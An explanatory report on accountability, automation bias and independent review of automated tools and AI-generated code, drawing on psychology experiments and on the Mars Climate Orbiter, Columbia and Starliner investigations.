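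NASA's inspection standard leads to a similar problem. It recommends a starting limit of 10 pages of code an hour and meetings of about two hours, because inspectors find far fewer defects when they work faster or meet for longer. At 50 lines a page, one meeting covers 1,000 lines. The team would need four meetings a week without the generator and 12 with it, each with at least three people who had prepared.

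Projects that are short of time can review less. NASA's *7.10*, the handbook page on planning inspections, says planners may have to reconsider which material to review in the time available. A team that rewrote its plan to cover only a third of the code could still comply with the peer review requirement.

The extra hours might otherwise be taken from inspections of other documents. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* examined 203 inspections at JPL and found that defects were densest in requirements and became much rarer as the work got closer to code. An hour moved from requirements to generated code might therefore find fewer defects, and a missed error in the requirements could end up in every version of the code the tool generates.

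A team short of time may also be tempted to discuss only the analysers' warnings, since these arrive already sorted and with line numbers. *Peer Reviews and Critical Software* (2014) warns that this does not replace a peer review, in which someone independent reads all the code. If the valve function closes the valve too late, an overflow analyser will not flag it, so the team could answer every warning without anyone looking at the timing.

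## Do personal accountability and a second reviewer make people check automation more carefully?

Sign-off rules are supposed to close that gap. The assumption is that a named person who has to answer for the valve function will make sure somebody checks the timing. Psychologists have tested versions of this assumption since the 1990s and found that accountability sometimes makes people check automation more carefully. The effect depends largely on what people have to answer for, and simply telling them that they are responsible may have no effect. A second reviewer also helps less than one would expect from simple arithmetic.

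Most of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. It leads to commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong prompt, and omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the aid didn't report it. For example, an engineer makes a commission error if she rewrites correct code because of a false warning, and an omission error if she misses an overflow because the analyser didn't flag it.

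In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

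Of the six events the aid missed, students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4, while students without it overlooked 0.2. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they could have caught the mistake by checking the gauges or map. But students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because it helped them with the other 88 events, so a manager who saw only the totals would have had good reason to keep it.

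Students who made more errors of either kind were also more likely to say that the aid had let them off-load responsibility. They said this after the task, so some may have been explaining away their mistakes. The result still fits Cummings's warning in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids can weaken a user's sense of responsibility.

### When someone has to answer

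In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability could restore that sense of responsibility. Students did a similar simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. Some expected to answer for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and some for a narrower part of the job, such as following the target or responding quickly. A control group did not expect to answer for anything.

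Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for tracking or speed did not have this benefit. A project manager who is accountable mainly for the delivery date might therefore watch the schedule closely without checking an analyser's results any more carefully.

The results with professionals were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style flight scenarios to pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

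Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little. Careful people may also both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case the feeling may not cause the checking. The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking only after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had predicted. The Auto-GCAS engineers described a similar link, saying they tested meticulously because they felt responsible for the pilots they worked with.

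Later experiments also had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy took longer, which may mean they thought more carefully.

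Kupfer and colleagues (2023) compared two messages for people choosing job applicants with an AI system's help. People checked the system's recommendations more when they were warned that it could make errors, but not when they were told that they were responsible for the decision.

This counts against a sign-off rule that consists of a responsibility statement above a signature. Telling reviewers how the tool has failed before might help more. For the valve function, the page with the approval box could also list the code generator's known timing faults.

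### Results and reasons

An organisation can hold people accountable for what happens or for how they decided. Under outcome accountability, the engineer who signs off the valve function must answer for it if the valve closes late. Under process accountability, she must answer for whether she examined the right evidence and reasoned about it sensibly, even if the valve always works.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on accountability and found that it can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed and care about accuracy and how they reached their answer. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they may simply agree. If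 they learn only after committing to a decision that they must explain it, they tend to defend it.

A sign-off can easily fall short of these conditions. An engineer usually knows that her manager wants the software released. If she wrote the function and has already told colleagues it is finished, she may respond to a request to justify it by defending it more than questioning it. Independent reviewers are better placed because they have not taken a position before they sign.

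Later evidence on process accountability is mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks, where each clue can be weighed separately, but not in more complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested both kinds of task in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* and found no effect on accuracy or strategy.

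Code review has a lot in common with the complex tasks. Suppose the half-second limit starts when the pressure rises, the sensor takes 0.2 seconds to report it, and the valve function takes another 0.4 seconds to act on the reading. The total is 0.6 seconds, which breaks the limit. A reviewer who had to justify her approval could correctly report that the function takes less than half a second and still miss the fault.

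In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy (outcome accountability) outperformed those held accountable for their reasoning (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. Process accountability led to better knowledge sharing, which improved other people's accuracy. Forecasters held accountable for both were more accurate than those held accountable for process alone.

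Unlike forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, an engineer who signs for a spacecraft function may never find out. A team could instead hold reviewers accountable for results that come sooner, such as faults that later tests find in code they approved. That would give reviewers useful feedback, but it might also give them a reason to argue that a fault was the test team's mistake.

### Newer experiments with AI

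People who sign for software need to be willing to say when they can't tell whether it is safe. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that AI advice makes them less willing to do so. Raising the stakes increased people's willingness to withhold judgement by about 9 percentage points without AI advice and about 6 points with it. The difference between these increases was not significant, so the experiment gives no sign that higher stakes cancel the effect of the advice.

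Extra caution would not be enough if people couldn't tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with 240 people, the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time. People overrode 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice. As a result, they relied on the AI appropriately in 64 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent if they had accepted all of its advice.

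The researchers also varied how they presented the advice. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed it but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. A sign-off rule could likewise make an engineer reject more of a code generator's output without helping her pick out the bad parts, and the team would then spend time replacing good code.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people working on AI-suggested labels were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. The report also finds that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and interface.

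### Two reviewers

Many organisations add a second reviewer to make up for the limits of one. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Each pair had a pilot, who operated the controls, and a co-pilot, who helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version of the study, also reports no benefit from a second person.

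The experiment also tested instructions that resemble a review rule. Some participants were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was told to verify everything and was also taught about omission and commission errors. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction.

Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen made a significant difference. Participants who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 for those who were only told to verify and 3.8 for those who could verify but didn't have to. Those who learned about the errors were no better at noticing events that the aid missed. Each combination of conditions had few participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the second person or the order to verify, but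 it gives little reason to expect a large one.

One explanation is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task when others share it. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews studies that used a simulated chemical plant to track how often people checked an automated system's decisions. People checked less when they worked in pairs. In one study, the two members of a pair together covered about as many decisions as one person working alone, which eliminated the benefit of the second person.

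People can also relax when the other inspector is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to find defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. The robot was quite reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those who followed the robot found 3.3.

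The people who searched after the robot still covered almost the whole board, took their time and rated their effort as high. The researchers think these people paid less attention to what they looked at. A review record that lists the files a reviewer opened and the hours she spent would not show whether she had done the same.

The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a different weakness. It missed errors because it left some lines unchecked. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked another AI model's drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure, such as a number with two digits swapped. It could look up the correct figures, and nine lookups covered every line. It checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it fixed the figure.

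A team could fix that weakness by requiring all nine lookups. A fix this simple is seldom available for code, because there is usually no reference copy that shows what each line should be.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. More generally, if the first reviewer misses a proportion *p*₁, the second misses *p*₂ and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the proportion that both miss is

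*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is the penalty when reviewers miss the same faults. The table applies the formula to invented miss rates.

| Situation | First reviewer misses | Second reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful, independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Second relaxes | 20% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
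| Both careful, similar blind spots | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Second relaxes, similar blind spots | 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 20% |
| Both relax | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |

If the misses of two careful reviewers have a correlation of 0.5, the pair lets through three times as many faults as it would if their misses were independent. The second reviewer misses 20 percent of all faults but 60 percent of those that got past the first. If she also relaxes, she finds nothing that the first reviewer missed. If both relax because each expects the other to be careful, they let through more faults than one careful reviewer working alone.

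Skitka's participants missed about 31 percent of the events that the aid didn't report. If one person missed events at that rate, two people working independently would together miss less than 10 percent. The pairs in the experiment missed far more, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reduced effort from that of difficult events that anyone would tend to miss.

Reviewers of the valve function could easily have similar blind spots. Two engineers from the same team may both assume that the half second starts when the sensor reports the pressure, and may both have read the same clean report from the analyser before they opened the code. A third reviewer would probably add less than someone measuring the delay on the flight computer, because a measurement doesn't depend on how anyone reads the code. The tester would still need to start timing at the right event, which is a reason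 to have her work from the original hazard analysis rather than the developers' summary.

This is the best argument for requiring IV&V groups to use their own methods. Separate management may protect a group from pressure to agree, but if the group uses the same analyser and checklist as the developers, its misses won't be independent of theirs. Separate management also can't stop developers from checking less carefully because they know IV&V will follow.

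### From students to engineers

Many of these experiments differ from engineering review in ways that could exaggerate automation bias. A student has seconds to notice a gauge while steering with a joystick, whereas a reviewer may have a week to read a module and can ask its author questions. The student also loses little by being wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and three studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias.

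*AI Knows Best?* (2025) similarly found that practising tutors over-relied less on AI suggestions about teaching than paid online participants did. But expertise doesn't remove the problem. Skitka also mentions a companion NASA simulator study in which pilot crews still showed automation bias.

In other respects, checking was easier in the laboratory than it is in engineering work. Skitka's students could check the automation by glancing at gauges that were always right. An engineer who doubts a code generator may need a day of testing to find out whether she is right, and the test equipment can be wrong too. Requiring a signature may not be enough to make engineers do that testing if people skip checks that take only a second.

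Accountability in an experiment usually means explaining oneself to a stranger for a few minutes. An engineer may have to face an accident inquiry or colleagues whose lives depended on her work, so fear of blame could affect her much more strongly, for better or worse.

Experiments with programmers come closer to the real task. Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, asked 51 programmers to judge repairs to C programs. One group saw repairs by "Bill", whom the researchers described as an experienced programmer. The other saw repairs by GenProg, a program that copies, deletes and replaces statements until the code passes its tests. The programmers were willing to use 76 percent of the human repairs and 41 percent of GenProg's, and rated the human repairs more trustworthy (5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0).

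This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but the repairs differed in more than their labels, since humans really had written one set and GenProg the other. Both sets fixed the faults that the tests exposed, but GenProg's changes often looked odd, and programmers complained more about how hard they were to follow. An earlier study by Ryan and colleagues had shown everyone GenProg's repairs and told some programmers that a human wrote them. Trust in the supposed human fell after programmers saw the code, while trust in GenProg stayed about the same. The programmers may have been reacting to code that didn't look like a person's work.

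Current AI models write much more natural-looking code, so reviewers may no longer get that warning. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to sort claims from thousands of blog posts and online discussions, then built a theory of how AI changes code review. Many practitioners believe that polished code makes reviewers less careful, and that reviewers approve changes with little scrutiny when there are too many to read. One wrote that banning "the AI did it" as an excuse improves reviews because code authors know they are responsible for the output.

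These are opinions, and some come from companies that sell AI tools. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as claims for others to test. In a separate analysis of public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, they found that more than half of the accepted changes written by AI agents in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for changes written by people.

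The improvement is less reassuring because in 40 percent of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, compared with about 22 percent for human changes. AI-written changes get more or less independent review than human ones depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if more changes are now reviewed, but less thoroughly.

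A safety-critical project should state in its rules whether the engineer who prompted an AI can also sign as the independent reviewer of its code. If she can, the record will show two parties even though only one person has looked at the code. She is also likely to share any misunderstanding in the prompt, because she chose it.

### A signature without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish raises a more basic objection to naming a responsible person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human nearest to it can take the blame, even if that person had little control over it, and that this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

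The manager who confirms that the orbiter's software meets its requirements could be in this position. She can't reread all the code, so she relies on summaries from the tests, analysers and reviewers. If the valve closes late and the orbiter is lost, investigators will find her name on the approval and could blame her, whether or not she had a realistic chance of finding the fault.

Green makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He finds that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that a nominal human check can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. Similarly, a software company's board that is promised a final sign-off could accept a code generator it would otherwise have rejected.

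Supporters of sign-off can reply that these objections apply only to bad sign-off rules. A named owner with enough time, the right information and the power to refuse can change the outcome, and other engineers will prepare better evidence if they know she might refuse. The experiments give this reply some support, because where accountability reduced automation bias, the students could see accurate gauges and were free to ignore the aid. But none of these experiments compared people who had that information and freedom with people who signed without them, so the reply remains an inference.

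Time is probably the easiest of the three to lose. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and targets turn human review into routine acceptance. The extra code that AI tools produce can add to that pressure.

Engineers seem to want a human check. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) studied a large software company where an AI agent drafts documents about system design and a person must approve each draft before anyone uses it. Eleven of the 13 practitioners they interviewed rejected AI output that no human had reviewed. One warned that the drafts looked so polished that reviewers might sign the approval table without reviewing them.

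An organisation can look for this by counting how often people refuse to sign. JPL's code owners, for example, disputed enough comments and warnings to show they were willing to object. If nobody has refused a sign-off in years, the teams may be fixing every problem before they ask for approval, or the signers may have stopped looking. Planting a few known faults in the material, as the researchers did in several of these experiments, would help show which explanation is right, provided someone removes the faults before flight.

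## What do spaceflight failures show about reviews that passed a wrong result?

After a spacecraft fails, investigators can start from a result now known to be wrong and trace who produced it, who reviewed it and why the reviewers accepted it. NASA has published such accounts of the Mars Climate Orbiter, the space shuttle Columbia and Boeing's Starliner capsule. All three cases involved an automated tool or a simulated test and went through formal reviews.

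### A file in the wrong units

Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth in December 1998. It used flywheels to control which way it pointed, and regularly fired small thrusters to stop the wheels from building up too much momentum. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A ground program called SM_FORCES calculated these pushes and wrote them to a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out the trajectory.

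The file's specification called for newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second equals 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45, according to the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999). The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight kept turning the lopsided spacecraft.

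On 23 September 1999, the orbiter should have passed 226 km above Mars. Later calculations put it at 57 km, well below the 80 km minimum that engineers thought it could survive, and NASA never heard from it again.

Anyone who had compared the file with its specification could have found the error. But the same board explains in its *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000) that the project had never identified this ground software as mission-critical, so it did not get the review that such software should receive. People verified the module and the navigation algorithms separately and missed the error both times. The board found no sign of an end-to-end test and could not establish whether anyone had done IV&V on the ground software. The orbiter's onboard software made the same calculation correctly.

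Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months, so the navigators made their own estimates of the thrusters' push from e-mailed notices of each firing. Within about a week of switching to the files in April 1999, they saw signs that the figures were too low. They could not easily measure the error, because Doppler tracking shows only motion towards or away from Earth and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. The spacecraft was also transmitting its own velocity figures, which might have exposed the mistake, but the navigators did not learn of them until long after launch.

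JPL had a formal report for such doubts, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report, but nobody filed one about this problem. The navigators discussed it by e-mail, and some project members did not understand what the formal reports were for. The navigators had joined shortly before launch and had not attended the main design reviews. Their team was flying three Mars missions, and only its leader and one other navigator worked on this one.

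The Space Review blames managers more directly, saying they would not respond until navigators could "prove the probe was off course". The Mars Climate Orbiter board says the navigators did not get their concerns across and the spacecraft team did not understand them. About an hour before arrival, new tracking data suggested that the closest approach could be as low as 110 km. The team had discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit but had not prepared or tested one, so it kept to the plan.

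The navigators kept relying on the file after they had begun to distrust it. A formal report would have required someone to resolve the discrepancy, but people could stop replying to an e-mail.

### A model outside its tested range

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 80 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day. To estimate the damage, Boeing's analysts turned to Crater, a formula for how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it as

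*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)⁰·⁴⁵ *d* *ρ*ₚ⁰·²⁷ (*V* − *V*₀)²ᐟ³ / (*S*¹ᐟ⁴ *ρ*ₜ¹ᐟ⁶).

Here *p* is the depth of the damage, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the debris, and *ρ*ₚ is its density. *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface, *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *ρ*ₜ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers obtained the constant, 0.0195, from experiments.

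For debris of the same proportions, doubling the diameter doubles the depth the formula predicts. Tests supported the formula for diameters between 0.4 and 2 inches and volumes of up to 3 cubic inches. The analysts entered a diameter of 6 inches, and the foam had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest piece tested. Its speed, density and proportions were within the formula's limits, so someone who checked the inputs one at a time would have found only the diameter out of range.

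The engineer who ran Crater had formal training and Boeing's certification, but he had used the tool only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Until that month, more experienced engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had performed or overseen Crater analyses. Boeing had just moved the work to Houston, and he did not consult the Huntington Beach engineers.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but the tests behind Crater's reputation as a "conservative" tool had used small projectiles. They were no basis for expecting an overestimate for debris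 400 times as large.

The team made a similar judgement about the front edge of the wing, made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. A related formula, which engineers had calibrated with ice in 1984, predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had foam hitting the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that the foam would not break through and did no further analysis of that area.

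The foam had in fact critically damaged that edge, according to the board's findings, as listed by Spaceflight Now. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

This was almost the reverse of automation bias, since the engineers overruled an alarming result from their tool. Believing the result would also have been wrong, because Crater's prediction was about tiles and its accuracy for such large debris was unknown. A well-calibrated engineer would have concluded that the model could not settle the question and looked for other evidence. The team tried to do this by asking for photographs of the wing.

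### A "mandatory need" for evidence

Engineers and contractors made three requests for images of Columbia in orbit. Two NASA managers asked the military what it could do, but Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, stopped the effort. She asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that she never directly asked the team analysing the strike.

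A contractor's manager told one of the team's co-chairs that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The team needed images to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before it could get them. Rodney Rocha, the other co-chair, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal close to irresponsible, but didn't send it because he didn't want to bypass his superiors.

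Earlier approvals had helped shift the burden of proof onto those who were worried. Under the shuttle's original requirements, its fuel tank should not shed foam that could endanger the vehicle, but shuttles kept shedding foam and landing safely. Managers gradually came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002, the tank on Atlantis lost a large piece of foam from the same area as the piece that later hit Columbia. Photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch.

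Managers assigned a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return. A Flight Readiness Review then formally accepted that it was safe to fly. During Columbia's mission, Ham privately called the reasoning for that decision "lousy". But anyone who now called foam a threat would have had to contradict the review that the board considered the shuttle programme's most rigorous, and many of the same people had taken part in it.

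On 24 January, the Debris Assessment Team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and that the foam was far larger than anything in Crater's test data. It still concluded that its limited analysis did not show a safety problem.

An hour later, McCormack summarised this for the Mission Management Team without the engineers' charts. He called Crater "their official evaluation tool", mentioned uncertainty about the debris and where it hit, and said the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Nobody asked a technical question. The word "official" was accurate, but the managers needed to know whether anyone had tested Crater on debris of this size.

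### Tests that stopped short

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. The capsule's clock was wrong by 11 hours because the software had taken the time from the rocket too early. The capsule missed the engine firing that should have put it in the right orbit, and NASA called off the docking.

Boeing had tested the software in small parts instead of simulating the whole trip from launch to docking, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*. The clock error arose before launch but caused problems only after the capsule separated from the rocket. If one test ends at separation and the next begins with a correct clock, the software can pass both despite the error.

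Engineers found the second fault while Starliner was still in orbit. The software had the wrong map of the thruster valves on the service module, a section that the capsule discards before re-entry. The wrong thrusters could have fired after separation and pushed the module into the capsule. Boeing corrected the software before landing.

For some of these tests, Boeing had used an emulator, a program that imitates hardware, in place of the real thruster controller. An emulator lets a team test before the hardware is available. But if its designers and the programmers work from the same mistaken description, the emulator and the software will match even though both are wrong. Testing one against the other then adds little, as does a second reviewer who is prone to the same mistakes as the first.

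A joint NASA and Boeing team made 80 recommendations. SpaceNews reports that the first 61 were followed by 19 about a separate communications problem. The best-known recommendation was to run an end-to-end test before each flight with as much real flight hardware as possible. The review found organisational as well as technical problems in Boeing's work, and NASA acknowledged that its oversight had been too light. NASA officials said they had perhaps watched SpaceX, which was also building a crew capsule, more closely because its methods were less familiar. NASA seems to have trusted Boeing's process partly because it resembled NASA's own.

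Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, also went wrong. Propulsion problems stretched a mission of 8 to 14 days to 93, and the capsule came back empty. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that investigators found hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural issues. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that "while Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it" (quoted by Ex Terra). Better software tests could not make up for weak qualification of the thrusters, but these later failures don't show that the software recommendations were wrong.

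### People who can say no

After the Columbia accident, NASA set up technical authorities, officials who rule on exceptions to requirements. Their funding and management are separate from the projects they oversee, so a project manager who wants an exception has to persuade someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. Under such a system, shuttle managers would have had to keep asking someone outside the project to accept foam loss that their own requirements did not allow.

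During Columbia's final flight, NASA had a senior safety official outside the shuttle programme, Bryan O'Connor, its head of safety and mission assurance. He had asked for a hazard assessment at the readiness review that followed the Atlantis foam loss. But when a colleague raised the possibility of getting military images of the shuttle during Columbia's flight, O'Connor said he would defer to shuttle management. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia board adds that the shuttle's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. An independent official has the power to object, but must choose to use it and needs enough technical knowledge to know when.

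The value of IV&V similarly depends on what the group examines. NASA had opened its IV&V Facility in 1993, well before the orbiter's launch. A group that checked only the flight software would have found the onboard calculation correct and could have missed the faulty copy on the ground. Tracing one thruster firing from the spacecraft to the navigators' trajectory would have given reviewers a much better chance of finding the fault.

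*Lessons Learned* (2000), NASA's official lesson from the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, tells projects to identify mission-critical software, have the right staff attend its reviews and check that all parameters use consistent units. The Mars Climate Orbiter board also wanted the technical staff who would use ground software to sign off on it. This makes sense because a navigator knows what the numbers are for and has good reason to ask about their units.

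### How NASA grades a model

NASA also wrote a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, partly in response to the Columbia findings. It first appeared in full in 2008. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements and assesses credibility using five factors that concern the model itself and six that concern a particular use of it. According to ESRD, a company that sells engineering simulation software, the scores run from 0 to 4.

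The standard did not exist in 2003, but its factors are easy to apply to Crater in plain terms.

| Assessment | Factor | Crater and Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Data pedigree: where the data behind it came from | Real impact tests, but with small projectiles |
| The model | Verification: whether it calculates correctly | A single formula that engineers could check by hand |
| The model | Validation: whether it matches reality | Cautious predictions up to 3 cubic inches, no evidence beyond that |
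| The model | Technical review of its development | Certified, but for a very limited set of impacts |
| The model | Management of its development | A 1966 formula for micrometeoroids, later modified for tiles |
| This use | Use assessment: whether the use suits the model | Far outside the tested range |
| This use | Input pedigree: where the inputs came from | Estimates from imperfect film, which proved remarkably accurate |
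| This use | Uncertainty: how well the team described it | Several debris sizes and impact points, but no known error for the formula at this size |
| This use | Robustness: how far the answer depends on the inputs | Highly dependent on where the foam hit, which nobody knew |
| This use | Technical review of the analysis | No consultation with the most experienced users, no technical questions from senior managers |
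| This use | Management of the analysis | A team with no clear place in the shuttle programme and no written technical paper |

Crater does fairly well on verification and input pedigree, but very badly on suitability for this use. Averaging the scores would hide that problem, since a model with ten 4s and one 0 would average about 3.6, even if the 0 meant nobody should use it for the job. NASA's two-part assessment helps by separating the quality of a model from its suitability for a particular use.

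The original scale also graded the qualifications of the people involved, which would have drawn attention to an analyst who had used Crater only twice. The 2024 version has no separate factor for qualifications. It covers training in recommendations, which projects may decline.

A very low score on a chart would have been harder to lose between the two meetings on 24 January than a spoken caution, but it would not have shown that the wing was damaged. Managers who already believed foam was harmless could have taken a low score to mean only that there was no good evidence of danger. The standard partly addresses this by taking into account how serious a decision's consequences are and how much the model influences that decision. When both are high and the model's credibility is low, the sensible next step is to get better evidence, which for Columbia meant photographs.

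The 2024 version, issued 25 years after the orbiter was lost, also turned some older advice into requirements. Projects that follow it must now record the units and coordinate frames of their models and track defects. However, the standard binds a project only if NASA's directives or contracts call for it, and a technical authority can approve changes to the standard's requirements. It applies to JPL, which ran the orbiter mission, only as far as JPL's contract specifies.

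Requirement SWE-070 in NASA's software directive obliges project managers to use "validated and accredited" models, simulations and analysis tools when these are needed to qualify flight software or equipment. According to NASA's history of the requirement, projects originally had to validate and accredit the tools themselves, but since version B they have only had to use tools that someone has validated and accredited. A note in version B refers readers to NASA-STD-7009 for the methods. Under NASA's guidance, the team should state what question the model will be used to answer, what decisions depend on it and what would happen if it were wrong.

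SWE-070 would fit Starliner's emulator well, if a contract applied it, because Boeing was using the emulator to test flight software. It fits the other two cases poorly because engineers used Crater to judge damage during a flight and SM_FORCES to navigate, and neither task qualifies flight software or equipment. A project could comply with SWE-070 and still repeat either mistake, unless another rule covered the tool.

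### Would stronger gates have stopped these errors?

The Mars Climate Orbiter and Starliner teams had checked the parts of their systems but not how they worked together. An end-to-end test could probably have exposed the factor-of-4.45 error in the orbiter's thruster data, and a continuous simulation from before launch could probably have exposed Starliner's clock error. Neither test needed a new scientific idea.

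Columbia is harder to explain this way, because the foam had been through repeated reviews. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar pattern in her 1996 study of the shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986. She called it the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from their own standards because nothing terrible has happened yet. In her account, Challenger's engineers and managers were mostly following the rules. Each formal approval made the next one easier, so the reviews helped make the risk seem normal.

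The foam decisions fit her description well. The first known loss of foam from the area involved in the Columbia accident occurred in 1983. Managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork for the next launch did not mention correcting the cause. In 1992, one office closed a similar case as an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that it was not a safety issue. These conclusions differed, but both allowed the next shuttle to fly.

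The safe landings were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The reasoning that Ham called lousy relied on 112 flights without dangerous foam damage. If all flights carried the same risk, 112 safe ones would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 2.6 percent, or one flight in 38. Before Columbia, NASA knew of only four flights that had lost foam from this area, and four safe outcomes can't rule out even a 50 percent chance of disaster each time at the same confidence level.

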